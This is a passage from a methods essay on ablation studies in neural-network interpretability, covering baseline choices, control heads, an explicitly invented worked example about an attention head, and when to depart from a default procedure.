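Recording several metrics takes little extra compute once the network has run. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest one large table with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. Disagreements between metrics can be informative. For one block in MambaVision-T, the real ablation lowered accuracy more than the scrambled control did, but lowered the log-probability of the right class less. The right class had nearly the same average rank among the 1,000 classes in both conditions, which suggests that the difference in log-probability mostly reflected confidence.

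### An invented example

Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head helps a network with 64 heads in each layer complete indirect object sentences. All the numbers in this example are invented. The researcher chose the head on one set of prompts and measured it on another. The gap is the average fall in the log-probability of the right name, and the fitted constant minimises that fall.

| Measurement | Gap (nats) |
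|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 1.60 |
| Mean ablation | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual ablation | 0.40 |
| Optimal ablation | 0.30 |
| 95th percentile of other heads in the layer, counterfactual ablation | 0.10 |
| The same head on an unrelated task, counterfactual ablation | 0.28 |

**The network uses the head's response to the input on this task.** This claim is supported, since performance drops by 0.30 nats even with the best constant the researcher found, enough to cut a probability by about a quarter. The counterfactual gap is also four times the level that only about three of the other 63 heads exceed. This comparison is weaker evidence if the researcher picked the head because it ranked first on the earlier prompts, since some head has to rank first. In that case, it mainly confirms that the ranking holds on new prompts.

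The researcher can't use the threshold of 0.10 to judge the optimal gap of 0.30. To judge that gap, they would have to fit constants for the control heads too.

The numbers don't support the claim that the head specialises in indirect objects, because the gap on the unrelated task is 70% as large as the gap on the main one. The difference of 0.12 nats between the two gaps may be real, but the researcher would need an interval for it and the same difference for the control heads.

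Deleting the head and putting nothing in its place increases the loss by 1.60 nats. Replacing its output with the best constant, which contains no information about the input, avoids 1.30 nats of that increase, so the head's information is worth 0.30 nats, not 1.60. An engineer who wanted a smaller network could keep the constant instead of the head.

None of these measurements can establish what the head computes, so they can't show that it identifies the indirect object. It might instead detect the repeated name, or copy a name that other heads have selected.

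The counterfactual gap is also 0.10 larger than the optimal gap. A paired value deletes no more information than a constant does, so if the effects of deletion and spoofing add up, at least 0.10 of the 0.40 comes from misleading information. The researcher could check this with a partner sentence that favours neither name.

A fair one-sentence report would be: "Counterfactual ablation of this head reduces performance by 0.40 nats on indirect objects and 0.28 on an unrelated task, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.10 for other heads in its layer." The other three gaps should appear next to this sentence.

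GPT-2 small has only 12 heads per layer, so a single head has 11 layer-matched controls and the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. A researcher working with that model could also use heads from neighbouring layers, or run size-matched nulls.

### When baselines disagree

In the example, three of the four baselines give similar answers. When they don't, averaging them would be a mistake, because they measure different things. The pattern often suggests a reason:

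| Pattern | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Zero far above mean | The network needs the component's average output | Report the constant and varying parts separately |
| Mean far above optimal | The average misleads later layers | Check whether the component ever produces values near its average |
| Counterfactual far above optimal | The partner favours a wrong answer | Try a partner that favours no answer |
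| Counterfactual far below optimal | The pair shares information that the task needs | Change more of the prompt |

The last pattern can also occur because the search for a constant failed, or because every constant gives the network misleading information. If the researcher can't find the reason, they should limit the claim to the baselines that support it.

### Cost and missing pairs

Following this default doesn't take long for small models. Huang ran the whole GPT-2 experiment, including random controls, in 199 seconds on one Apple processor without a GPU. Size-matched nulls need one more run for each shuffle, but several nulls can share the computation before the ablated block.

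The full procedure is harder to run on large models, mainly because of the fitted constants. A reasonable compromise is to screen all the components with a fast approximation and run the full procedure only on those named in the claim. The choice of screening method can change which components get the full procedure. Li and Subramani found that two such methods gave circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components, a smaller overlap than between the circuits one method gave for two different tasks. Screening with a second method is therefore worth the extra computation.

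A more serious problem is that suitable pairs may be impossible to make for general behaviours, as Li and Janson note. In such cases, mean or resample ablation over a stated reference set is a better default than Zhang and Nanda's suggestion of adding noise to the key words, given their own evidence against noise. With this default, the researcher has to make a broader claim, because they can no longer say which detail of the input the component responds to.

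### Whether a default hides the question

Miller and colleagues write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." On this view, a standard baseline would define the task before anyone had discussed it. If every study of indirect objects used pairs of prompts that both call for a name, researchers could all agree on a circuit that leaves out how the network predicts that a name comes next.

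This is a good argument against a single baseline for all studies. It is weaker against a default that starts from the claim, because the researcher has to say whether predicting a name is part of the task before choosing the pairs. Researchers may still pick claims for which pairs are easy to make, or copy a standard sentence about assumptions without thinking about it. Lin and Liu expect some of this and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from box-ticking. One practical check is whether the researchers name a result that would have made them withdraw the claim.

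### Reasons to depart from the default

Zero is sometimes a sensible replacement value even when the goal isn't to study outright removal, as in networks trained with dropout and some weight-sparse models. It also suits most autoencoder features, which are already zero on most tokens.

Comparing a new circuit with one from an older paper is another good reason to depart from the default. The researcher should first repeat the older paper's procedure on both circuits, then run the default on both.

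Claims about safety may need a stricter test. If a developer claims that nothing outside a certain circuit can trigger a dangerous behaviour, a small average gap is poor evidence, because a rare combination of values might still trigger it. Searching for the most harmful ablation would be more relevant than searching for the least harmful one.

In early exploration, a quick scan with one baseline and no controls is a reasonable way to find candidates, provided the researcher tests them properly before making claims about them.
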